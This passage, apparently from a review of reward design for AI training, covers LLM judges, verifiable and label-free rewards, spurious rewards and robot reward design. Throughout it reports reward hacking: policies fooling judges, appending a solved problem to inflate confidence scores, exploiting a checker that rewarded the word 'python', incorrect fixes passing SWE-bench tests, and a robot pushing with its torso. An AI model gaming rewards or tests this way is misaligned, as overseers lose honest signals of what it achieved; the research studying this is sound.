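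Such a mistake can spread even when the policy does not game the judge. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of these correctly, but one strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers. After training, on questions outside the training set, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so training had not erased the knowledge. The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem. Training with a majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss.

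AI judges may also favour machine-written text. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), they preferred a model's version of an academic paper section to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. Scoring with standard rubrics favoured the model every time. However, AI judges preferred human work when they compared summaries. If the experts' sections were better, as the comparison assumes, training on these verdicts would move the policy further from expert writing. Rubrics adjusted to match a set of expert-written sections reversed the result on new papers.

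### Do stronger judges solve the problem?

The best evidence that stronger judges are harder to exploit comes from Mahmoud's runs with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Its rate of wrongly credited criteria did not rise, and the policy's HealthBench score was still improving when training ended. In the experiment on capitals, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger judge than the others, caused no loss of former capitals.

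Liu and colleagues found that policies trained against larger judges that scored without reasoning peaked higher and declined later. Every policy had still hacked its judge by the end, so a run that ends without hacking may have been too short. Their reasoning experiment shows that a policy with eight billion parameters can find outputs that fool much larger models.

Even a judge that applies its rubric correctly can reward the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original model with the policy trained on medical questions using GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to errors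 or faults it should avoid. A stronger judge would apply the same rubric more exactly, so the rubric itself needs to improve.

Stronger judges therefore fix many marking errors, at least for a while, but they don't fix a badly specified goal. In Mahmoud's most successful runs, the judge had about 17 times as many parameters as the policy. A developer training its best model has no judge that far ahead of it, and in DeepSeek-V4 the judge and the policy are the same model.

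## Can automatic checks or a model's own confidence replace a judge?

Some tasks need no judge because software can check the result, for example by comparing a maths answer with a known solution or by running tests on a program. Researchers call a reward from such a check a verifiable reward. Self-praise in an answer can raise the score a language model gives it, but if the correct result is 5,050, the check will still reject 5,000.

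### Checking an answer and testing a program

Suppose the problem is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The model is prompted to put its final answer in a box. The software compares the boxed answer with the stored answer of 5,050 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It doesn't check the reasoning, so a response that reaches 5,050 through two mistakes that cancel out also gets a reward of 1.

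Suppose a coding task is to write a function that returns the median of a list. The software runs the function on inputs with known results: [3, 1, 2] should give 2, and [4, 1, 3, 2] should give 2.5. A function that sorts the list and returns one of the middle items passes the first test but fails the second, so it scores 0. If the tests had included only lists of odd length, it would have scored 1.

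*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made one way of learning from such rewards well known, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same question, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and the software compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 responses are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary, is 0.43. Each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right responses more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

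DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero this way, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text. During this training, DeepSeek showed it no worked solutions and rewarded it for correct final answers and for following the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. The developers did not use trained reward models at this stage because they had seen models learn to exploit flaws in them during large training runs.

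Automatic checks taught R1-Zero to solve problems, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek used more than these checks to make the released model, R1. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model produced more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also added reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

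Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that most open reasoning models now rely on this kind of training. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) also credit it for part of the success of Google's Gemini 2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3. It is now used for proofs as well as short answers. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because they were hard to check, but Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on millions of maths problems that software had translated into a formal language, in which a program called Lean can check every step of a proof.

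### Who writes the problems, answers and tests

People had written most of R1's reasoning problems for other purposes. The 26,000 maths questions came from exams and competitions. There were also 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects with their tests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them generated by software.

For one set of contest problems, the original tests were not public, so a language model wrote programs to generate new ones. DeepSeek threw out tests that rejected solutions known to be correct and kept those that caught solutions known to be wrong. This filter worked only because contestants had already submitted both correct and wrong solutions. DeepSeek's 2026 pipelines reduce this dependence on earlier human work by creating tasks and reference solutions automatically.

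The checks also make mistakes. Answer-matching programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for example "0.5" when the key says "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. Software tests tend to err by accepting incorrect code. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bugs, a program searching for loopholes found an incorrect fix that passed. In one study, however, 61.9% of tests written by language models were defective and rejected the correct fix. Even Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the original problem.

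For errors that occur at random, Gupta and Joshi give a simple formula for how much of the learning signal survives:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

A checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of right ones has a J of 0.8, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. When J is 0, the reward carries no information, and when J is below 0, training favours wrong answers. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. The model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 76% when all rewards were correct. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

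Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are much worse. When a checker wrongly rewarded responses that contained the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic problems ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The same happens with AI judges, where the harm also depends on which errors the policy can find.

### Voting without an answer key

If nobody has an answer key, the model's own answers can provide one. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, have the model answer each question 64 times and treat the most common answer as correct:

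reward = 1 if the response gives the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12. In ten attempts, the model answers 12 six times and gives four different wrong answers. 12 wins the vote, and all ten rewards match those an answer key would give. On a second problem whose answer is also 12, the model answers 10 five times, 12 three times, and 15 and 18 once each. This time 10 wins the vote. The five responses that answered 10 earn 1 and the three right ones earn 0, so only two of the ten rewards, those for 15 and 18, are correct.

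He and colleagues work out what happens when training continues. If p is the share of responses that give the most common answer, a full round of training changes it to:

new p = g × p / (g × p + 1 − p)

Here g is a number above 1 that grows as the drift penalty gets weaker. With g at 2, the two problems develop like this:

| Round | First problem: right answer | Second problem: right answer | Second problem: popular mistake |
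|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 20% | 67% |
| 2 | 86% | 12% | 80% |
| 3 | 92% | 7% | 89% |

The model becomes confident on both problems, and nothing in the reward shows which of the two it has got wrong.

The method can still work well. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 questions without their answers, and its accuracy on them rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500 it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, about as high as with training on the real answers. The model also improved on tests it had not been trained on. Other models benefited less. On AIME, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to 0%.

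At the start of the AIME run, only 37% of the voted answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This happened because the model's wrong answers varied so much that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of responses. If two responses out of ten share a wrong answer and the other eight are wrong in different ways, the software correctly gives those eight a 0. The 92% figure makes the method look better than it is, because both responses it rewards in this example are wrong.

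Voting also requires answers that software can match. Two good summaries of the same article will almost never be identical.

### Confidence as a reward

Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, needs no matching answers. It rewards a model for being confident as it writes. If the model spreads its probabilities evenly over the whole vocabulary, it has no idea what comes next. The reward, called self-certainty, measures how far the probabilities are from even:

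self-certainty = average over the response of −(1/V) × Σ ln(V × p)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, p is the probability of each token, and the sum runs over all V tokens. With a four-token vocabulary, equal probabilities of 0.25 score 0. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 score 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08.

The team trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems, one with this reward, one with an answer key and one with a vote, and tested each on school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH-500) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

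| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Self-certainty did slightly worse on maths but was the only reward that improved programming. Zhao and colleagues think this is because it rewards the whole response, not just the final answer, which encourages the model to explain its reasoning before writing code.

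Some of the gain comes from learning how to respond. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training because it often wrote repetitive nonsense when given a chat prompt. After training on its own confidence, it scored 71.1%. It could probably already do much of the school maths and learned mainly to give a usable answer.

Confidence is also easy to exploit. When the team measured it with a fixed copy of the starting model, the policy learned within about 100 steps to add a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. The policy did not learn this trick when the reward was the current model's confidence, but Gupta and Joshi report that training with this reward collapsed in longer runs by other teams.

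### Another model's probabilities

A model that is confident and wrong will reward its own errors, so Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, use a second model. This model, the verifier, reads the response and reports how likely it would have been to write each token itself:

reward for a token = ln(probability the verifier gives to that token)

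For example, if the question is how to say "good evening" in French and the verifier gives "bonsoir" a probability of 0.80 and "bonjour" 0.05, their rewards are −0.22 and −3.00. The verifier doesn't write a verdict or need training as a judge, and the method works on open-ended requests with no single answer.

The researchers trained small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) using a version of Google's Gemma as the verifier. Two AI judges compared the results, with ties counting as half a win. The trained models beat their starting points 52.5% to 71.4% of the time. The paper describes one of them as matching a model trained on preference labels with DPO, but it won only 44% of its comparisons with the DPO model, so it was somewhat worse.

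Gorbett and Shirazi also tried a verifier with random parameters, which contain no information about language. A policy trained with it still beat its starting point 55.8% of the time, compared with 70% for the best real verifier. Part of the improvement therefore didn't depend on what the verifier had learned. The rest probably came from imitation, since the reward favours text that Gemma would have written. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, so the method reuses any human feedback in Gemma's training. They did not test long runs, in which a policy might drift towards bland text that is easy for the verifier to predict.

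### Gains from random rewards

The random verifier is a small example of a larger problem for all these methods. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some of which carried no information about the right answer or were plainly wrong. Their results on MATH-500 were:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
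| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

In a Qwen model, random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. So when a Qwen model improves after training on votes or confidence, those signals may not be the reason.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit, but can fall only to 72%. A token at 10% can move only between 8% and 12%. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so over many updates the limit favours whatever was already likely. For this model, that included reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps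 with maths. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains or none. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains on MATH-500 to memorised answers in Qwen models.

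But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on synthetic problems with a different model, OLMo-2. They trained two versions of it on the same responses with the same random rewards. One version was from just before its developers began adding more specialised training data, and the other was from just after. When the responses came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later version gained 13.7.

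In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. Neither the questions nor the rewards in that training contained any maths, so the model must already have had the ability but not used it reliably. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards help only when a model has such an unused ability. Results varied too widely between runs for random rewards to be a practical training method, but they are a useful control. A developer who claims that a label-free reward works should show that it beats a random one.

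### Why long runs collapse

He and colleagues, who include some of TTRL's creators, trained Qwen3-1.7B without labels on about 17,000 maths problems, using five rewards based on votes or confidence. At first, training on votes worked as well as training on an answer key. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The team adjusted the training settings for all five methods, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

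The methods failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Voting and self-certainty declined more slowly.

Wrong answers that win the vote seem to be the main cause of the collapse under voting. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared ordinary voting with a version that ignored every problem on which the vote was wrong. Ordinary voting soon collapsed, while the other version stayed stable. Developers would need an answer key to know which problems to ignore.

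More samples don't solve this problem either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. In a small sample, a wrong answer can win by chance, and more attempts reduce that risk. But if the model's most common answer would still be wrong after a million attempts, there is generally no way to detect the error from the vote without outside information.

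The damage may also not show up in average accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and became able to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't before. Yet their average accuracy stayed level or rose, presumably because they had become more consistent on problems they could already solve.

### When label-free training helps

The 2026 studies agree that label-free training works best when the model's confident answers are usually right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had a model answer each problem 64 times and found that very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong. Answers of intermediate frequency were unreliable, so a developer could give them less weight.

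In He and colleagues' tests, stability also depended on the number of problems. Training stayed stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking on 512 or more. In one run, the initial vote was wrong on nearly all 32 problems, yet the model still improved on other tests. With so few problems, it apparently learned some wrong answers without changing much else, and improved its general way of working.

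*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) proposes that collapse occurs because updates on separate problems partly push the model in the same direction, and these pushes add up. Above a certain number of problems, the model collapses abruptly. Removing the shared part of the updates prevented collapse, and restoring that part caused collapse. Models that were confident from the start never collapsed. But the theory's forecasts for individual runs were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

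Outside checks can make longer training possible. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an external tool can overturn a popular wrong answer before the model trains on it. Gupta and Joshi describe another system that used Lean to check the voted answer. It averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with an answer key.

### The gap between judging and generating

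A self-rewarding language model writes responses, judges them and trains on its own judgements. DeepSeek-V4 does this for tasks that are hard to verify. This can work, despite seeming circular, because recognising a good response is often easier than writing one.

A model can learn from its own judgements only where it recognises good outputs better than it produces them. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly, and when it judges its answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 18 right and 8 wrong, so 69% of the accepted answers are right, and training on them should make the model better. If it instead accepts 60% of right and wrong answers alike, the accepted set is still 20% right and there is nothing to learn. If it accepts 60% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, because it rates its own mistakes highly,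 only 14% of the accepted answers are right and training makes the model worse. In the earlier formula, J is 0.8, 0 and −0.3 in these three cases.

He and colleagues tested this with a number puzzle called Countdown, which might ask for 30 using 4, 6 and 9. Finding 4 × 9 − 6 takes some searching, but checking it takes two steps of arithmetic. Small Qwen3 models that judged their own solutions improved much more than models rewarded for low uncertainty. A version already trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The version without that training improved with only one of two judging prompts, so the gap depends on both the task and the model's ability to judge. Countdown is also an easy case, since a few lines of code could check every solution perfectly.

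As a model improves, its remaining mistakes can become harder for a judge to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. A compiler or proof checker doesn't have this problem.

Model judges are promising for long summaries, since leading models preferred human summaries to model-written ones. They are less promising for research proposals, because in TASTE no model's agreement with experts was clearly better than chance.

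### A good score for research agents

AI agents can do some research well when a reliable score replaces that kind of judgement. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known failures of language models to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to prompts designed to get round safety training. Public benchmarks already measured each failure. The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them on small open models, looked at the scores and tried again. They had to improve several safety benchmarks at once without making the model much less capable.

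The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. Anthropic, whose model Claude powered the agents, reports that the best methods also worked on safety benchmarks withheld from the agents, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. An agent that had only learned to game its target benchmarks would probably have failed these extra tests.

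For deception, the agents' best ideas closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, while the average idea from experienced human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favours the agents, which could also improve their ideas by repeated testing, but it still shows how much easy, repeated measurement can achieve. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because people already knew how to measure them, whereas an agent looking for a failure that nobody has described would have no score to improve.

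Summarisation has automatic scores too, but none covers the whole aim. Software can check that a summary has fewer than 100 words and that every number in it appears in the source. A summary that copies the article's first two sentences would usually pass both checks, even if the main finding is in the last paragraph. Adding a check for key facts means deciding which facts are key, and that depends on the reader. A doctor and a patient, for example, need different summaries of the same drug trial. A model's confidence doesn't help with this choice, and another model's probabilities show only what that model would typically write. So developers still use judges for such tasks, often with a rubric.

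## Can a simulated robot learn a complex movement without human feedback?

A backflip can't be checked against a correct answer, so in 2017 a person had to judge a simulated robot's attempts by comparing 900 pairs of clips. Researchers have since found three ways to replace that person. A language model can write the reward as computer code, a vision model can score pictures of the robot, or the robot can copy a movement somebody has already performed.

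### Rewards written by a language model

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for 29 simulated robot tasks. The prompt describes the task and includes the part of the simulator's code that lists what a reward can use, such as the position of each fingertip, but it contains no example rewards. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and the software trains a policy on each one that runs without errors. A separate fitness function then scores how well each policy did the task. GPT-4 receives the best reward function with a summary of its training run and writes 16 new versions. After five rounds, the software keeps the reward function whose policy scored highest. *Eureka* ran this search five times per task, for a total of up to 400 training runs per task.

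In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target angle. GPT-4's first reward included this term:

rotation reward = exp(−20 × mismatch)

A later version changed the 20 to 30. With a mismatch of 0.05, this lowers the reward from 0.37 to 0.22, so the policy has to match the angle more closely to score well. The first version also added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which rewarded the hand for staying away from the object. The later version rewarded closeness instead.

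The training summary helps with such repairs because it lists each term's value at several points during training. For example, a term that never changes probably contributed nothing to what the policy learned. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, the average result across nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

Eureka's rewards did at least as well as rewards written by experts on 24 of the 29 tasks. Eureka had an advantage because it chose among many attempts using the same fitness function that decided the result, but the expert rewards benefited from training settings that researchers had tuned for them.

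Eureka also taught a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen. It first wrote a reward for turning the pen to random positions, which was used to train a policy. With the same reward, the policy then practised the sequence of positions that makes up a spin and learned to complete many turns in a row. Policies trained in only one of these stages could not complete a single turn. People had planned the two stages and defined the spin, so the training needed more human guidance than a one-line request.

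### Replacing the fitness function

In Eureka, the fitness function replaces the person who compares clips, and people had written one for every task. On the 20 two-handed tasks, it was 1 for success and 0 for failure. A policy can rarely learn directly from such a score, because a robot that starts with random movements may never succeed and would then always receive 0. Eureka's rewards give partial credit for progress, and the fitness function shows which of these rewards lead to success.

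A fitness function can also leave out part of what people want. When Ma and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run, they tried replacing the fitness function with a person's written comments on the robot's behaviour, which brought human judgement back into training. The robot trained this way ran a little more slowly but more steadily, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

Each new movement also needs a new fitness function. In *MimicAgent*, Nayak, Parameswaran and colleagues (2026) had to write one for every new skill to test Eureka on a four-legged robot with wheels. The function for a side flip measured whether the robot turned over in the air and returned upright. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which applies the approach to a racing game, assumes no fitness function is available during the search. Success may be too vague to define in numbers, or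 only human experts may be able to assess it.

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) have the language model write the fitness function too. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a description of the robot and a goal, such as making a humanoid run forward as fast as possible. The model proposes a way to measure progress towards the goal and writes code to calculate it from the robot's recorded movements. It does this three times, and LEARN-Opt chooses which reward to keep by a vote among the three programs' results.

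Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five standard tasks. LEARN-Opt's best runs were comparable to Eureka's, and clearly better at opening a cabinet. But the average run of either system did worse than the simulator's default reward on every task. A developer would therefore have to repeat the search and pick out a good result. Cardenoso and Caarls did this with human-written metrics, so the experiment doesn't show that LEARN-Opt could have identified its own best run. Both systems used GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, so a stronger one might be more reliable. The tasks also had easily measured goals, such as running fast, whereas a goal like moving gracefully has no obvious metric.

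*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reward Design Agent (RDA), a system developed at Meta that chooses rewards by how the movement looks. GPT-5 splits an instruction into subtasks, such as placing both hands on a box. After each policy has trained, GPT-5 receives pictures of the policy's attempts, along with the reward values, and scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, with a written reason. The software keeps the reward with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses the written reasons to revise it.

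In one task, a humanoid had to stand behind a package and push it to a goal. Early in the search, it got the package there every time, but by leaning on it with its torso. A fitness function that recorded only success would have given this behaviour a perfect score. GPT-5's assessment noted weak hand contact, and its revised reward gave credit for pushing only when both hands touched the package. Over five rounds, a score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect.

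Across four whole-body tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 on this score, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for hand-written rewards. It completed the tasks only 42% of the time, slightly less often than Eureka. GPT-4.1, not a person, scored the videos, so if it misses the same faults as GPT-5, the scores are too high. RDA no longer uses a fitness function to choose between rewards, but it still uses people's definitions of success to write them. The code in GPT-5's prompts included each task's success condition, and the prompt for revising a reward gave the success rate.

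### Scoring pictures against a sentence

A vision model can also supply the reward itself, with no reward code. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a model that learned from pictures paired with captions. CLIP converts a picture into a list of numbers and a sentence into another list of the same length. Its training made the two lists similar when the sentence describes the picture. The reward measures this similarity:

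reward = (t · i) / (|t| × |i|)

Here t is the list for the sentence and i is the list for a picture of the robot. The top line multiplies each number in t by the matching number in i and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the product of the two lists' magnitudes, so that only their direction counts. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If "a humanoid robot kneeling" gives (3, 4), a picture that gives (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, while one that gives (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.60. The policy gets a higher reward for making the robot look like the first picture.

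Much of a picture, such as the colour of the floor, has nothing to do with the task. To reduce the influence of such details, the researchers added a second sentence, "a humanoid robot". The difference between the lists for the two sentences is roughly what kneeling adds, and the software shrinks the parts of the picture's list that are unrelated to this difference.

The researchers tried eight poses on a simulated humanoid:

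| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg, arms crossed | 0% |

A single member of the research team labelled 100 attempts at each pose, counting an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. The team used these labels only to evaluate the robot, not to train it. An independent rater might have judged borderline cases differently, but that would hardly explain the gap between 100% and 0%.

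Rocamonde and colleagues attributed the failures to known weaknesses of vision models, such as poor spatial reasoning. The robot learned to kneel or do the splits only with the largest public version of CLIP. Realistic images also mattered. In a simple task where a car has to climb a hill, training failed with the simulator's plain graphics. After the researchers added textures that made the scene look like a car on a mountain, training succeeded every time with most settings.

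### From poses to movements

CLIP scores one picture at a time. This works for a pose such as kneeling, because a robot that is kneeling in every picture is doing the task, but a backflip depends on the order of the pictures. A backflip video played in reverse shows a front flip, yet CLIP gives both videos the same total score because they contain the same pictures. A policy could also find the one position that best matches "a robot doing a backflip", perhaps upside down, and try to hold it. OpenAI's hand-written formula for the backflip avoided both problems by including the speed of backward rotation, which a still picture does not show.

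A model that takes in a sequence of frames can, in principle, tell a backflip from a front flip. RDA and *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) both use such a model to assess a policy after training. The second system trains simulated bodies with muscles and bones. Its vision-language model receives a video of the movement and a list of the reward's terms and weights, then writes a detailed critique that a language model uses to change the reward code.

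In both systems, code still calculates the reward at each step, partly because of cost. One RDA search on a whole-body task trains 40 policies for 10 million steps each, so having GPT-5 score every step would take 400 million assessments. Assessing only sample attempts is much cheaper, and adding this visual assessment to a Eureka-style search still raised the average score for following instructions from 0.35 to 0.82 on two test tasks.

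Video models have therefore become useful for identifying what is wrong with movements, but these experiments don't show that they can judge fast ones. Imperfect perception of fine visual detail is one of RDA's stated limitations. A flip lasts about a second, so a model that receives only a few frames could easily miss a bad take-off.

### Copying recorded movement

Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning*, describe writing a reward for a flip as "nontrivial and often impractical". The usual alternative is to give the robot a recording to copy, called a reference motion, which contains the position of every joint and of the whole body at each instant. Many current systems use a reward based on DeepMimic, a 2018 system for simulated characters:

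reward = Σ w × exp(−k × e) − penalties

Each term in the sum covers one quantity, such as the joint angles, the speed of the body or the position of the feet. The error, e, is the squared difference between the robot and the reference at that instant. k sets how strict the term is, and w sets how much the term counts toward the sum. With k at 5, a perfect match gives 1, an error of 0.1 gives 0.61 and an error of 0.5 gives 0.08. The penalties discourage jerky commands and movements beyond the limits of the joints.

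The target changes from moment to moment, so a robot that stays upside down matches the reference for a backflip only briefly. People choose the reward's terms, weights and strictness, but they can then use the same reward for many movements, whereas the formula that OpenAI's staff wrote in 2017 worked only for a backflip.

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, used one such reward to train a single policy on 11,151 recorded human motions. Software had adapted these motions to the body of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Training took about 25 hours on one graphics card. In simulation, the robot then completed all 1,024 test motions without falling, although the policy had not trained on any of them. The robot's elbows, knees and other key body parts were on average 4.4 cm from where they should have been.

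The test motions included walking, dancing and stretching. They came from motion capture, which records a person's movements with studio equipment. Such collections contain few violent movements, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence that a simulated robot can learn flips.

### Martial arts from video

Video is a cheaper source of athletic movement. *KungfuAthleteBot* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned 197 training videos of national-level martial artists into reference motions for the G1. In the clips with jumps, body parts move on average about five times as fast as in AMASS, a large motion capture collection that Amadio and Mingo Hoffman also used.

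Software estimates the athlete's pose in every frame and then adapts it to the robot's proportions. The result looks smooth but often breaks the laws of physics. The body floats in the middle of a jump, and the feet sink into the floor on landing. Some earlier projects threw such clips away, while KungfuBot and ASAP, two humanoid systems from 2025, masked or shifted the impossible frames. Lei and colleagues repair the clips by making the body fall as gravity requires:

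height = peak height − ½ × g × t²

Here g is 9.81 metres per second squared and t is the time since the peak, so after 0.3 seconds the body should have dropped 0.44 metres. The software finds most landings automatically, but a person has to settle the ambiguous ones.

A video also doesn't show the forces in the joints. In a backflip, a robot's knee motors have to work very differently from a person's knees, so the robot may not be able to copy the movement exactly. Lei and colleagues therefore allow large deviations from the reference at first and tighten the limits later.

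Lei and colleagues also change where practice begins. Training usually starts each attempt at some point within the motion, and a common method picks the points where the robot's errors are largest. If the reference motion is faulty, those points may be mid-air positions that no robot could reach. Lei and colleagues instead favour points where the body is moving slowly, such as before take-off or after landing. The policy then has to learn how to get through the jump on its own.

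The trained policy performed fast martial arts movements on a real G1 robot and got up from falls in about 0.7 seconds. Its training included no recordings of people getting up. It learned to recover because many practice attempts began with the robot fallen, and additional reward terms penalised faults such as slipping feet.

Imitation is harder when nobody with a similar body has performed the movement. Fahmi and colleagues work with a bicycle robot, for which no large collection of recorded movements exists. They still used imitation to train a front flip, and the real robot performed it as part of a longer routine in more than 20 consecutive trials. They point to earlier work in which imitation succeeded even though the original reference movement was physically impossible.

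### Movements written by a language model

A language model may be able to write the reference motion if a rough and physically impossible one is good enough. In MimicAgent, a language model plans the stages of a movement and then writes code for the path of the body and feet. For a front flip, the code turns the robot through 360 degrees in the air and lands it on all four wheels. Software plays the motion without simulating any forces and runs a few checks that don't depend on the skill, such as whether the feet pass through the ground. If the motion fails, the model revises the code, with at most three rounds in total. Reinforcement learning with a tracking reward then finds a physically possible version.

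Nayak and colleagues argue that movements are far easier to write than rewards, for people as well as for language models. With Claude Fable 5.1, 87% of prompts produced a motion that matched the description. They tested seven skills, including a front flip and a side flip, and had 57 people rate videos of the trained robots. Eureka was less reliable on the new skills, even with a hand-written fitness function for each one and 80 candidate rewards per skill.

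A reference motion can look right and still be too hard for a robot to learn. RoboForge, the system described in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), therefore trains a policy up to three times per task, and GPT-6 Astra can revise the motion, the reward or both between runs. In one task, a gorilla-shaped robot attempting a handstand swung its legs outwards and lost its balance. GPT-6 Astra changed the motion so that the legs folded in before the body turned over, and the robot then completed the handstand.

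In a study with 57 participants, people rated videos of 19 tasks on four simulated robots:

| What GPT-6 Astra did | Average rating |
|---|---|
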